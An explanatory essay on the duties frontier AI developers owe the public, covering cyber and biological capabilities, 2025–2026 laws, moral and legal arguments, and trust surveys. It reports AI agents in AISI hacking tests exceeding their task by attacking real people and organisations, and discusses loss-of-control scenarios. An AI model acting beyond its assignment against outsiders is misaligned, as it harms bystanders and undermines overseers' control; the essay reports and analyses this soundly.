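# What AI companies owe the public when they control dangerous capabilities

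## What dangerous capabilities do AI companies control?

Frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, are companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. Their models write software and answer scientific questions. Agents, which are models connected to tools such as a web browser or a command line, also carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. Many of these skills can also be used to do harm. For example, a model that can help engineers find and repair a flaw in a bank's software can also help a thief find it.

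A dangerous capability is something a model can do that could severely harm many people if someone misused it or nobody controlled it. One example is breaking into a secured computer network without human help. The company that trained the model largely decides how to test for such a capability, who may use it and what to tell everyone else. Few laws govern these decisions, and the earliest began to apply only in August 2025, so what these companies owe the public is only partly a legal question.

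### Misuse and misalignment

AI models can cause harm through misuse or misalignment. In misuse, a person deliberately does harm with a model's help, as when a criminal has a model write the code for an attack on a hospital. In misalignment, a model acts against what its developer or user intended, without anyone directing it to. The AI Security Institute (AISI), the British government's body for testing advanced models, encountered misalignment in its own work. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes how agents in a test of hacking skill took sustained action against real people, which was not part of their task.

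The two routes call for different defences. A company can fight misuse by training its model to refuse harmful requests, checking who its customers are and closing suspicious accounts. None of these measures helps when the user is honest but the model does something it wasn't meant to do. After its own case, AISI tightened limits on the agents' internet access, began monitoring test runs in real time and reconsidered how it designs the tests.

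An incident is an event in which a model causes harm or crosses a limit that someone had set for it, as happened at AISI. Each law on the subject has its own, narrower definition of the incidents a company must report. A near miss is an event that could foreseeably have become an incident but did not. The AISI event would have been a near miss if a firewall had stopped the agents before they reached anyone outside the test.

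Outsiders learn about these risks mostly from two kinds of company document. A system card comes out with a model and reports its tests, risks and safeguards. OpenAI published one in early 2025 for deep research, a tool that searches the web and writes reports. A safety framework is a standing policy on which capabilities require which tests and safeguards. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two levels. A model at the "High" level must have strong safeguards before release, and one at the "Critical" level must have them during development, even if the company doesn't plan to release it. METR, an independent American research organisation that tests AI models, introduced the idea of such frameworks in 2023. Its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counts twelve companies that have published one.

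### Cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control

The best-measured danger is cyberattack. AISI tests for it with cyber ranges, which are simulated networks of computers, services and weaknesses that a model must work through. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete a range called The Last Ones, which imitates a small and weakly defended company network. AISI found that a later version of the model completed it in 6 of 10 attempts, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed it in 3 of 10. AISI then built harder ranges. The hardest, Zero Energy, has stronger security controls, and its builders did not deliberately include a way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) reports that those two OpenAI models solved it in every run they completed. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had failed in every attempt.

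AISI ran these tests with the models' cyber safeguards switched off, so the result shows the capability that OpenAI controls and that others could use if the safeguards failed or somebody stole the model. It does not show what an ordinary customer could do. The tests also used a simulated network rather than a real one, but the network had no planted route, which removes one of the usual reasons for discounting such a test.

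AI models could supply expertise that an attacker lacks for making biological or chemical weapons. In early 2025, according to METR, OpenAI judged that versions of deep research without safeguards were close to giving novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. Under its framework, OpenAI counts anyone with a basic relevant technical background as a novice, and judges whether help is meaningful by comparing it with the tools available in 2021. Anthropic ran uplift trials to measure how much access to Claude 3.7 Sonnet helped novices, and also tested how much of the work of acquiring a pathogen the model could automate.

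OpenAI's judgement of its own product is nearly two years old, and models have improved a great deal since, so it is better read as a minimum than as a description of current models. An attacker with good advice still needs materials, equipment and some laboratory skill to make a weapon. It is harder to establish how much a current model helps with those needs than whether it can break into a simulated network, because nobody can safely run the full experiment.

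Loss of human control means that the people responsible for a model can no longer steer or stop it. The extreme case, a model that copies itself beyond anyone's reach and pursues its own ends, remains hypothetical, but milder cases have happened. AISI's agents acted against real targets in a small number of runs. *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that the agents ran on models from both Anthropic and OpenAI and attacked both organisations and individuals. Other testers also had incidents in 2026. These events show that a capable agent with internet access can go beyond its assignment and affect people unconnected to it. They don't show how often models go astray in ordinary use, because the agents had been instructed to hack something.

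The companies had prepared for these dangers unevenly. In METR's survey of December 2025, eleven of the twelve frameworks covered chemical or biological weapons in some form. Only three, from Google DeepMind, Naver and xAI, listed misalignment or loss of control by name. Several others tracked closely related abilities, such as a model's ability to replicate itself or automate AI research. Automating AI research does no direct harm, but it could bring all the other capabilities sooner.

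### Who is at risk

Dangerous AI capabilities can harm people who never buy AI products, whereas people can avoid most other dangerous products by not buying them. A cyberattack on a hospital or a power company hurts the people who depend on those services, a pathogen can infect people whether or not they use a chatbot, and an AI agent on the open internet can reach anyone with an online address.

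"The public" includes people in quite different positions. Users at least have a contract with the company, and they can read the system card, complain, or leave. Bystanders, like the people whom AISI's agents acted against, agreed to nothing and may not know that a model was involved. Organisations whose systems a model has entered need more than a general warning. They have to know when and how it got in and what it accessed or changed, because they must fix the vulnerability and may need to tell their own customers.

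People in other countries have the least say over AI companies. A model trained in California is sold in much of the world, and an attack made with its help can happen anywhere. A resident of Nairobi cannot vote for the legislators who regulate the company, and the incident reports that American state laws require go to those states' agencies.

### What the company knows and others do not

A company that runs a model on its own servers holds logs of what users asked and what the model did. If a user spends a week using the model to probe the computers of several water utilities, the company may be the only party able to see the pattern, because each utility sees at most the activity on its own systems.

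Access to test results is also unequal. The public gets a summary, and customers can't reliably tell from daily use what a model could do without safeguards. Outsiders can test for that only if the company lets them. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which explains how companies can comply with EU law, recommends that evaluators get, where appropriate, a version of the model with minimal safeguards, the results of earlier tests, and at least twenty business days for testing before release (Kodama and Chen, *Frontier AI safety regulations*, 2026). Test results can also become outdated when a model changes but keeps its name. For example, the version of Mythos Preview that AISI tested later in the spring completed a range, Cooling Tower, that no model had solved before.

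The gap is widest for models that a company has not released, even under a law meant to provide transparency. *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), as reproduced in AGORA, a database of AI laws, requires a developer to publish a report on a new model when it makes the model available to third parties. A model used only by the company's own staff doesn't require this report. Large developers must instead send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months, and those summaries are exempt from public records requests. A company may also redact what it publishes to protect trade secrets, its own cybersecurity, public safety or national security, though it must describe and justify the redactions as far as those concerns permit. There are decent reasons for each of these provisions, but together they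 mean that the public may have no right to know about the most advanced model in existence at a given time.

Companies also have limited knowledge of what their models can do and how people use them. A test that fails to draw out a model's full capabilities will understate the danger, and METR found that only seven of the twelve frameworks include a commitment to do so. Some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers that training produces, which anyone with suitable hardware can then run. These developers have no logs of what others do with the model and cannot take it back. In tests during 2025, open-weight models trailed the leading ones on cyber tasks by 6 to 10 months. AISI measured a smaller gap in 2026 but warned that this did not predict whether open-weight models would match the latest jumps. If the pattern holds, a company has exclusive control of a dangerous capability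 for only months, and its warnings during that time are the most useful to people who will have to defend themselves later.

### The laws and the outside bodies

Four laws place binding duties specifically on frontier developers. Three are American state laws with nearly the same core provisions. These three apply to anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million have heavier duties, including publishing a safety framework.

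- California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, as the National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) sets out. It is the only one of the three in force in December 2026.
- New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Under the text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, it covers models that companies develop, deploy or operate at least partly in the state, and a new office in the Department of Financial Services will administer it.
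- Illinois's SB 315, which the governor signed on 6 July 2026, is the first state AI law to require independent audits, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. Most of it starts on 1 January 2027. The duties to publish a framework and to undergo audits follow a year later, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes.
- The EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, and the European Commission has had the power to enforce them since 2 August 2026. All providers of such models in the EU have duties of documentation. The safety duties fall on the most advanced models, for which the threshold is 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American figure, unless the regulator grants a waiver.

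A draft US Senate bill would override the state laws and give the federal government power to block unsafe models, as Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*.

The laws also differ in the harms they cover. All three states define a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must contribute by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by committing a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by evading control. An attack that a human hacker directs step by step with a model's help therefore seems to fall outside the definition, however much damage it does. The European rules cover cyber offence in general, so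 they don't have this gap, and they also cover harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights (European Commission, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, 2026).

Two outside bodies matter besides METR and AISI. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), is the American government's testing body. It works with AISI, its British counterpart, and in July 2026 the two published a joint study of a Chinese model, NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, enforces the EU's rules for general-purpose models and is the only one of the four bodies with a regulator's powers. It can demand information and access to a model, and the Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide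 turnover or have a model withdrawn from the market, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. The AI Office prefers to start with technical talks and reserves these powers for when talks are not enough.

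## Why would a company owe the public more than the law requires?

A frontier developer can obey all of these laws and still leave people exposed to dangers they know nothing about, such as those of a model that only its staff use. Any duty the company owes outsiders in such a case must come from something other than the law. Promises are one source, but they bind only the companies that make them. Philosophers and lawyers have given reasons why a company might also have duties it never agreed to: it has created a hazard, others are vulnerable to its choices, it alone knows of a danger, it exposes people to risk without their consent, or it has power over them.

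### Creating a hazard

John Rylands and Jehu Horrocks, who owned an English mill, had a reservoir built to supply it with water. The site was above disused mine workings, whose old shafts were filled with only soil and rubbish. When the reservoir filled, the water broke through the shafts, ran along the old passages and flooded the mine of a neighbour, Thomas Fletcher. The mill owners had left the work to an engineer and a contractor and knew of no weakness in it. In *Rylands v Fletcher* (1868), the House of Lords held the owners liable anyway.

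The Lords adopted a rule that Justice Blackburn had stated in the lower court. Someone who brings a thing onto his land for his own purposes must keep it in "at his peril" if it is likely to do harm by escaping, and must normally pay for the damage if it gets out. Lord Cranworth added that this holds "however careful he may have been". Blackburn defended the rule as fair because the neighbour had done nothing wrong and no harm could have happened if the owner had not brought the water there.

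Blackburn's reasoning applies to AI in four steps. A company creates a dangerous capability for its own purposes. It knows that the capability could hurt outsiders if it got out of control. Those outsiders did nothing to cause the danger. Whoever creates a hazard under these conditions should contain it, and should make good the damage if containment fails. The first three steps are factual claims, and they are hard to dispute for a model that can break into a well-defended test network unaided. The fourth is a moral claim, but a fairly modest one. Whoever stood to gain from the reservoir should pay for the damage when it fails, even if building it wasn't wrong.

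The Lords also limited the rule by contrasting two earlier disputes between owners of neighbouring mines. When water seeped naturally from the upper mine into the lower one, the upper owner owed nothing. But an upper owner who had pumped up extra water, which then flowed into his neighbour's mine, had to pay for the damage. By analogy, an AI company is responsible for the danger it adds, not for what an attacker could already do with publicly available information. Uplift trials such as Anthropic's estimate how much danger the company has added, so they matter morally as well as technically.

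The reservoir is a good model for misalignment, in which nobody directs the harm. When AISI's agents attacked real targets, AISI was running them, so it shared the duty to contain them. The reservoir is a worse model for misuse, because the harm also depends on another person's choice, and the company can object that the blame belongs to that person.

Suppose a locksmith teaches an evening class, and years later one of the pupils burgles a house. Most people would blame the pupil alone, because the skill was ordinary and the locksmith had no reason to suspect the pupil and no control over what happened after the class. If the pupil had asked how to open a particular neighbour's safe while the neighbour was away, a locksmith who explained it would share the blame, though the burglar would be no less guilty.

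A company that runs a model on its own servers has even more control than this second locksmith, because its model does the work one request at a time, and the company holds the logs and can close the account. A developer that publishes its model's weights is more like a locksmith who has written a manual, so it must consider the dangers before publication. The law on nuclear power follows the same principle. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) points out that nuclear operators remain liable for harm that third parties cause if the operators failed to provide adequate security. A company must therefore take precautions against the crimes it can foresee, though it is not guilty of every crime its customers commit.

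### Vulnerability and dependence

In *Protecting the Vulnerable*, the political philosopher Robert Goodin gives a broader ground for duties to strangers, one that doesn't depend on who made the hazard. He starts from duties that nearly everyone accepts, such as those to family, friends and colleagues, and argues that they rest on vulnerability rather than on commitments like promises, which many people take to be their basis. As *The Vulnerability Principle* sets out his view, we have special responsibilities to protect others to the extent that they are specially vulnerable to our choices or dependent on them. Strangers can be vulnerable to our choices too, so we can have these responsibilities to people to whom we have promised nothing. *The Stranger Ethic* uses the familiar example of the Good Samaritan, who helps an injured traveller he has never met.

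A hospital is vulnerable to a frontier developer in this sense because it cannot repair a software flaw it doesn't know about, and whether it learns of the flaw in time may depend on what the developer chooses to test, release and report. Under Goodin's principle, the responsibility also grows with the vulnerability, so a developer would owe more to a small water utility with no security staff than to a bank that employs hundreds of specialists.

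The word "specially" helps keep the principle from applying too widely, since everybody is vulnerable to countless other people. A company's responsibility is greatest when it alone controls a capability. Once several others have the same capability, the hospital no longer depends on any one of them in particular. Specialists seem to divide responsibility in a similar way. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 experts, who judged the public most vulnerable and, for most risks, gave primary responsibility to the developers of general-purpose AI and to governments, regulators and standards bodies. A survey can't prove that a duty exists, but the study's comparison with aviation and medicines shows that this pattern is ordinary. Airline passengers, for example, are the most exposed to a crash, while manufacturers and regulators are the most responsible for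 preventing it.

It is less clear who could claim such a duty. Fletcher was one man with one mine, whereas "the public" is nobody in particular, and a duty that nobody can claim may look like no duty at all. An example in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, by the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, helps to answer this. He imagines three chemicals, with 1,000 people exposed to each:

- The first causes a rare liver cancer in 0.5% of them. Hardly anyone else gets this disease, so doctors can identify the five victims.
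- The second raises the rate of leukaemia from 1.0% to 1.5%. About fifteen people fall ill, and ten of them would have done so anyway, but nobody can tell which ten.
- The third raises the rate of lung cancer from 10.0% to 10.5%, a difference too small to tell apart from chance.

Suppose several chemicals each make five more people ill, but the victims of some are harder to identify. If a manufacturer owed nothing to victims whom nobody can name, it would be better off poisoning people in ways that are hard to trace. A model that made fraud or extortion slightly more common would also cause harm that is hard to trace.

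The objection does point to a problem with enforcement. A promise gives the person it was made to a right to have it kept, but *Vulnerability vs. Voluntarism* explains that Goodin's account allows for responsibilities that give no individual such a right. People who cannot know they are victims cannot complain, so someone else must be able to hold the company accountable on their behalf.

### Knowing what others cannot know

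Suppose a chemist discovers that a common cleaning product can be turned into a poison in an ordinary kitchen. She didn't make the product and has never sold it, so she hasn't created the hazard, but it would still be wrong for her to tell no one. The danger is serious, the people exposed to it can't find out for themselves, and she could tell somebody with little effort or risk to herself. When all three conditions hold, staying silent leaves others exposed to harm that a warning might have prevented.

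Her duty is to get the knowledge to people who can use it for protection, which is narrower than a duty to publish everything she knows. If she published the recipe, she would create the hazard herself. She should first tell the manufacturer, which can change the formula, and hospitals, which can prepare a treatment. If the manufacturer ignored her, she would have reason to go to a regulator, and perhaps eventually to warn the public in general terms.

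A frontier developer meets the three conditions more often than most companies, because it holds test results and logs that no one else can see. But if the duty depends on knowledge, it seems a company could escape it by testing less. The argument about hazards is needed to explain why the company must test. A company that builds a dangerous capability has to find out what it has built, unlike the chemist, who found her danger by chance and had no duty to look for it. Knowledge may also fail to reach the people in an organisation who need it. Lord Cairns observed in *Rylands* that the engineer and the contractor seemed to have noticed the filled-up shafts, though the mill owners who employed them did not know about them.

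The philosopher Joseph Heath derives a similar duty from economics. Markets serve people well only if buyers and sellers know what they are dealing with, so the obligations he gives managers include reducing gaps in information. They also include minimising costs to outsiders, according to the Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of *Morality, Competition, and the Firm*.

### Imposing risk without consent

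Drivers put pedestrians at some risk without asking their permission. If people had an absolute right not to be put at risk, almost all activity would have to stop. An argument from consent therefore has to start from the weaker premise that people have a right not to be exposed to serious risk unless somebody can justify it to them. One good justification is that the risk is part of a fair practice from which they also benefit. Pedestrians may drive too, and lorries bring their food. Bystanders to AI development have not agreed to the risk that companies impose on them. So unless they get a reasonable share of the benefits and the protection, the companies wrong them even if no disaster happens.

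Even if a company is right that AI's total benefits exceed its total harm, the risks it imposes can still be unfair. Hansson gives the example of a gas leak in a chemical factory. The manager can send in the only available repairman, who will have a 90% chance of dying, or release the gas outside, where 10,000 people will each face a 0.1% chance of death. Releasing the gas would kill about ten people on average, so minimising expected deaths means sending in the repairman. Hansson holds that a rational manager may still refuse to do so, because it would be unfair to the repairman. AI usually spreads its risks more thinly, but Hansson's point also applies to a risk spread over many people. If the mill's profits had been ten times the damage to the mine, Fletcher would still have had a fair complaint unless somebody compensated him.

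The economist Milton Friedman opposed this view of business. In *A Friedman doctrine* (1970), he argued that an executive works for the owners and should generally make them as much money as possible within the law and "ethical custom". He argued that an executive who spends more on reducing pollution than the law or the company's own interest requires is spending other people's money. The executive is in effect levying a tax and deciding how to use the proceeds, though nobody elected him to do either. Friedman also doubted that executives would know how to spend the money well.

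Friedman accepted significant limits on the pursuit of profit. He required companies to compete "without deception or fraud", which rules out lying about a product's dangers. He also accepted that owners may choose a purpose other than profit, which a manager must then pursue. More importantly, he defended markets on the ground that everyone in them cooperates voluntarily, without coercion. That defense doesn't cover harm to a patient whose hospital goes offline in a cyberattack carried out with an AI model, because the patient was never a party to the transactions that paid for the model.

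Heath builds his reply to Friedman on cases like this. *The Corporation's Place in Society* (Rauterberg, 2016), a review of Heath's work, explains his argument that the pursuit of profit has no special moral standing of its own, and that society permits it because competition usually makes people better off. That permission lapses when a company can push its costs onto outsiders or exploit their ignorance, because competition then fails to make people better off. On this view, a company that pays to keep its model from harming a hospital is not giving away its shareholders' money, because it had no right to earn money by endangering the hospital. The reply doesn't answer Friedman's objection to general good works, such as an executive funding the opera at the owners' expense.

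Friedman also admitted that voluntary agreement is sometimes impossible, and thought that politics should then decide. He argued that people who want companies to do more than the law demands have failed to persuade a majority and are trying to get their way undemocratically. This is a fair objection to companies that invent public policy, but a much weaker one to companies that only take more care than the law requires, since a legislature can still demand more or less of them.

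Laws are also slow and incomplete. Rauterberg notes that enforcement is costly, that authorities can't detect all wrongdoing, and that even responsive democracies have trouble passing desirable laws. AI makes the delay worse. OpenAI's models mastered AISI's hardest cyber range before two of the three American state laws had taken effect. Legislators also get much of their information about the danger from the companies. Heath adds that a company should not oppose regulation that would correct the market's failures, which tests whether it is sincere about leaving matters to elected lawmakers.

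### Power over other people

Friedman found it intolerable that executives should act as unelected public officials. But a company that decides who may use a dangerous capability, and how much risk everyone else will bear, makes decisions of a public kind even when its only motive is profit. The philosopher Seth Lazar asks what could justify such power. In *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* (2022), he defines power as the ability to shape other people's prospects, options and attitudes when they cannot do the same in return, and he argues in four steps:

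1. Power over others always needs justifying, because it exposes them to wrongful interference, makes them less than equal and takes decisions out of the community's hands.
2. A good purpose is not enough. The powerful must also act in the right way, within known rules that people can enforce, and they must have a right to the power in the first place.
3. When the stakes are high and someone uses power to govern, which means to settle and enforce the rules of an institution, the community must be able to check that these conditions hold.
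4. The community can check only if the powerful can explain their decisions. They therefore owe it an explanation.

To show why secrecy defeats authority, Lazar imagines a town that uses a computer to pick 100 litter constables at random and keeps no record of the choice. The next day, none of them can prove they are entitled to give orders, so he argues that the town has not given them any authority. A company is in a similar position if it asks the public to trust its safety rules but nobody outside can check how it applies them.

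The argument applies best to the rules a company sets for its users. Lazar's examples of decisions that may need explaining include which prompts ChatGPT refuses. The argument applies less clearly to bystanders. The mill owners endangered Fletcher but did not govern him, and a developer can likewise expose a stranger to risk without setting any rules for her. She has a stronger complaint that the developer put her at risk without her consent.

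Lazar also demands less than full disclosure. An explanation must let a reasonably competent citizen judge whether the company is using its power properly, but it can describe the system of decision-making rather than every decision, so a company can keep some secrets. Lazar rejects the claim that a company can earn its power by using it wisely. He argues in *Lecture I* (2024) that weighing costs and benefits cannot justify governing power, and that the right to exercise it must come from the community subject to it, through democratic procedures. He makes a stronger case that companies lack this right than he does for how they might get it. It isn't obvious who could grant it when a company's model affects people in a hundred countries who share no legislature.

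### If a less careful rival would take the lead

A company might accept all these arguments and still say that restraint is useless. If it holds back a model or spends a year on safeguards, a less careful competitor will overtake it, and the public will be worse off. Rauterberg, though sympathetic to Heath, makes a more general version of this argument. He argues that competition drives out companies that give up profit for ethical reasons, and that owners dismiss the managers responsible. He imagines ExxonMobil adding to its prices the climate damage its fuel causes, which one government review put at $85 per ton of carbon dioxide. Its share price would plummet, and new owners would buy the company cheaply and reverse the policy.

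The risk that a less careful rival will take the lead is a serious objection to restraint that would slow a company down, but much of what the public might ask for wouldn't slow it down. A company doesn't lose its lead by admitting that a test was inconclusive or by telling a water utility about an intrusion. Where restraint would slow the company down, the objection depends on how close the rival is, how much less careful it is, and whether the company would use its lead to make anyone safer. The company judges these matters in its own favour unless someone else can check them. If it causes harm, it can't excuse itself merely by saying that somebody else would have done the same.

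Heath hopes that managers in the same industry could build enough trust to hold back together. Rauterberg mentions doctors as a profession whose shared norms do restrain profit, but he also warns that each member of such an agreement would be tempted to break it, as members of price-fixing cartels are, and that less scrupulous newcomers would enter the industry. If he is right, companies' fear of rivals is a reason for rules that bind them all. The 2026 expert study likewise concludes that voluntary action is not enough when companies compete and outsiders bear the harm.

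### Could technology companies be fiduciaries?

One proposal for such rules borrows from the law on doctors and lawyers. They are fiduciaries, which means the law requires them to act in good faith for clients who depend on them and can't easily check their work. In *Free Speech in the Algorithmic Society*, Balkin (2018) argues that many digital companies are in a similar position, because they learn a great deal about their users while the users can see little of what the companies do. He calls these companies information fiduciaries. They would owe their users confidentiality, care and loyalty, and would have to hold anyone they shared the data with to the same duties, according to the abstract of a later Balkin essay reproduced in *Fiduciaries* (2020). He would ask less of them than of a doctor, but above all he says they must not act like con artists, who win people's trust in order to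 betray it.

The legal scholars Lina Khan and David Pozen attacked the idea in *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries*, using Facebook as their example, and summarise their case in *Symposium*. They argue that a public company's directors already owe loyalty to its shareholders, whose interests will often conflict with those of users when its revenue comes from advertisers. Facebook collects personal data as a condition of access to a network, whereas a doctor needs a patient's secrets to treat her. Most users don't understand the arrangement well enough to have agreed to it. Khan and Pozen worry more that the fiduciary label would make lawmakers complacent about the companies' size and business model, which they consider the main source of harm.

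Balkin argues that duties to users are compatible with managers' duties to shareholders. *A General Defense of Information Fiduciaries*, on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, adds that accepting the critics' arguments would undermine regulatory techniques common in other industries, especially finance. Some of the criticism also applies less to AI companies than to Facebook. A company has more reason to serve users who pay for its model themselves, and a model that answers a question about someone's symptoms is more like a doctor than a social network is. The concerns about consent and the companies' size apply equally to AI companies.

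A more basic limit is that the proposal cannot cover strangers, since Balkin says a fiduciary relationship presupposes a contract or something like one. His later version would cover anyone whose data a company collects, including some people who are not customers. It would still exclude a patient whose hospital is attacked with a model's help, if the developer had never collected her data. Loyalty to users could even work against her, because a company that owed the attacker strict confidentiality as a user might hesitate to warn the hospital. Therapists have faced the same conflict, most famously in the Californian *Tarasoff* case.

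To protect people who have no contract with a company, Balkin turns to nuisance law, which deals with harms such as pollution. *The Three Laws of Robotics in the Age of Big Data* (2016) proposes that businesses should not use their advantages in information and computing power to shift the harms of their activities onto the general public. He developed this idea of "algorithmic nuisance" for automated decisions about jobs and credit, so applying it to cyberattacks or weapons goes beyond his examples. But the reasoning transfers easily, because the wrong lies in shifting harm onto outsiders. A company can also owe this duty to the public as a whole, since a public nuisance interferes with a right that everyone shares, and public officials can usually sue over it when no individual can.

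### Five duties

Together, the arguments support duties of care, candour, warning, fair treatment and answerability, though they support some more strongly than others. A company could meet one of these duties while neglecting another.

A duty of care is an obligation to take reasonable steps to avoid foreseeable harm to others. For a frontier developer, these steps include looking for dangerous capabilities and containing any it finds. Matching its competitors' precautions doesn't prove that a developer has taken reasonable care. Kierans and colleagues cite a 1932 American case about a tugboat without a working radio receiver. Most tugboats had none, but the court still found a breach of duty, because a radio cost little compared with the cargo lost without one. Under the stricter standard in *Rylands*, the owner pays for the harm even if he took every care. How far courts would apply either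 standard to AI is a separate, legal question.

Candour means telling the truth about what a model can do, what the tests failed to establish and what has gone wrong. It has the widest support of the five, since even Friedman forbade deception. The arguments from knowledge and power support a stricter duty than his, because a company can mislead people without saying anything false by publishing only its good results.

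The duty to warn is more specific. The company must reach the people who can prevent a particular harm, whether or not they are customers. It must do so early enough for them to act, and without showing attackers how to cause the harm. A frank system card doesn't fulfill this duty if a utility that needs to repair its network will never read it.

The duty to treat people fairly follows mainly from the argument about consent. A company should not expose some people to a risk while reserving the benefits and protection for others, and it should treat similar cases the same way. If it shares a defence against a new attack with its largest customers, a small hospital facing the same attack also has a claim to that defence, unless sharing it more widely would help the attackers.

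Answerability is the duty to explain one's conduct to someone who can judge it and impose consequences. Victims who can't be identified need someone to act for them, and if a company cites pressure from rivals as an excuse, someone else needs to check that claim. Answerability is the only one of the five duties that a company cannot fulfil alone, because it requires an outsider with the information to judge and the power to act.

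## What makes trust in an AI company deserved?

Few outsiders yet have that information and power. In the meantime, a hospital or a water utility has to decide how much to trust what a frontier developer says, though it can't inspect the models or read the logs. It could mistakenly believe a company that hides its failures, or ignore a warning from one that has looked carefully.

### Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

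In *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), the philosopher Annette Baier describes trust as reliance on someone's good will. The person who trusts gives the other a chance to do harm and expects the other not to take it. Baier separates this from mere reliance. Immanuel Kant's habits were so regular that his neighbours could tell the time by them. If he had slept in one day, he might have disappointed his neighbours, but he wouldn't have betrayed them, because they had only counted on his habits. Shoppers who no longer trust one another may still rely on security guards to scare off anyone who would poison the food on the shelves.

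A bank may rely on a developer to report a break-in because a regulator would fine the developer for staying silent. But the bank trusts the developer only if it also expects to hear about a break-in that nobody else would ever have discovered. A frontier developer knows many things that outsiders would never discover, so fear of penalties secures only part of what the public needs from it.

It is hard to tell whether a company has good will, though, because its employees disagree, its leaders leave and its investors have aims of their own. The philosopher Onora O'Neill, who gave the BBC's Reith Lectures on trust in 2002, looks for qualities that outsiders have a better chance of checking: whether a person or institution is competent, honest and reliable in the matter at hand. That is what trustworthiness means here. O'Neill wants people to trust the trustworthy and refuse to trust the rest,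 and she rejects the common view that society needs more trust. The investors who gave their savings to the fraudster Bernard Madoff had plenty of trust, but it was misplaced. If a company conceals its incidents, it is good for the public to trust it less.

Trust also has to be specific to a task. O'Neill gives the example of a teacher whom you might trust to teach a class but not to drive the school minibus. Similarly, a developer may be excellent at keeping its customers' data private but poor at noticing what its agents do on the open internet. A company can also be honest without being competent, since it can truthfully report every incident it knows of while knowing of hardly any.

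### Can a company in a race meet the test?

The political scientist Russell Hardin gave an account based more on self-interest in *Trust and Trustworthiness* (2002). On his view, I trust you in some matter when I believe you have a reason to look after my interests because they are mine. Usually the reason is that you want our relationship to continue. It isn't enough that we happen to want the same thing. Two strangers in a leaking boat will both bail, but neither has a reason to help the other once they reach the shore.

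A bank that pays for a model every month comes closest to passing Hardin's test. The developer wants the bank to renew, so it has a reason to care about whatever the bank can notice, such as wrong answers and outages. It has less reason to care about a risk the bank can't see. A hospital that buys nothing from the developer has no relationship to continue. Goodin's principle implies that the developer owes the hospital protection, but on Hardin's account the hospital still needs a reason to believe the developer will provide it.

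The developer has some reason to protect strangers, because a disaster would bring lawsuits, new laws and lost customers, but competition can make that reason too weak. In a hypothetical case, another month of testing would cost a company $50 million in lost sales and cut the chance of an accident causing $10 billion of damage by one percentage point. The testing would prevent $100 million of damage on average, so it is worth doing. But if the company expects to pay for only a tenth of any damage, testing saves it just $10 million, leaving it $40 million worse off. It would benefit financially from the testing only if it expected to pay for more than half of the damage.

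A company in a commercial race can therefore meet Hardin's test only in matters where other people's losses also hurt the company. Liability and fines can extend this to more matters. Hardin accepted that institutions can give people reasons to be trustworthy, and that some people are trustworthy out of moral conviction, as many who work on AI safety at these companies may well be. But he doubted that ordinary citizens could know enough about a government's officials to trust them in his sense, and the same doubt applies to a large company. Outsiders can't verify the convictions of its staff or know whether those staff will prevail in disputes just before a release.

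Baier would say that a company which reports incidents only for fear of a fine has earned reliance rather than trust. Reliance is enough for a hospital that needs a warning, as long as someone is likely to catch a company that stays silent. If no one is, the hospital depends on the company's character, and evidence of character comes mostly from what the company did in the past when honesty was against its interests.

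### What people said in 2026

Opinion surveys measure people's trust, not whether it is deserved. They also measure trust in different things: the technology, the companies that make it, and the governments that might regulate both.

Americans had little trust in the leaders of AI companies. The Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 3% had a lot of trust in them, 21% some, 29% not so much and 45% none. Quinnipiac interviewed 1,202 adults from 24 to 27 September, with a margin of error of 3.5 points, according to Claims Journal's *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (2026). The interviews ended two days before President Trump announced that AI executives had agreed to voluntary safety measures, so the poll doesn't measure reactions to that promise.

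In May, Gallup and Bentley University asked 3,270 adults, "How much do you trust businesses to use artificial intelligence responsibly?" (Bentley University, *Business in Society Report 2026*, 2026). Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) found that 27% answered "a lot" or "some", down from 31% a year earlier but still above the 2023 and 2024 levels. Among adults under 30, that share fell from 30% to 20%.

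These two results concern different groups, though they sound alike. Gallup's question covers any business that uses AI, such as a shop with a chatbot, while Quinnipiac's covers the leaders of AI companies but doesn't specify what people might trust them to do. Neither measures whether people would trust a frontier developer to tell them if its model had broken into their water company.

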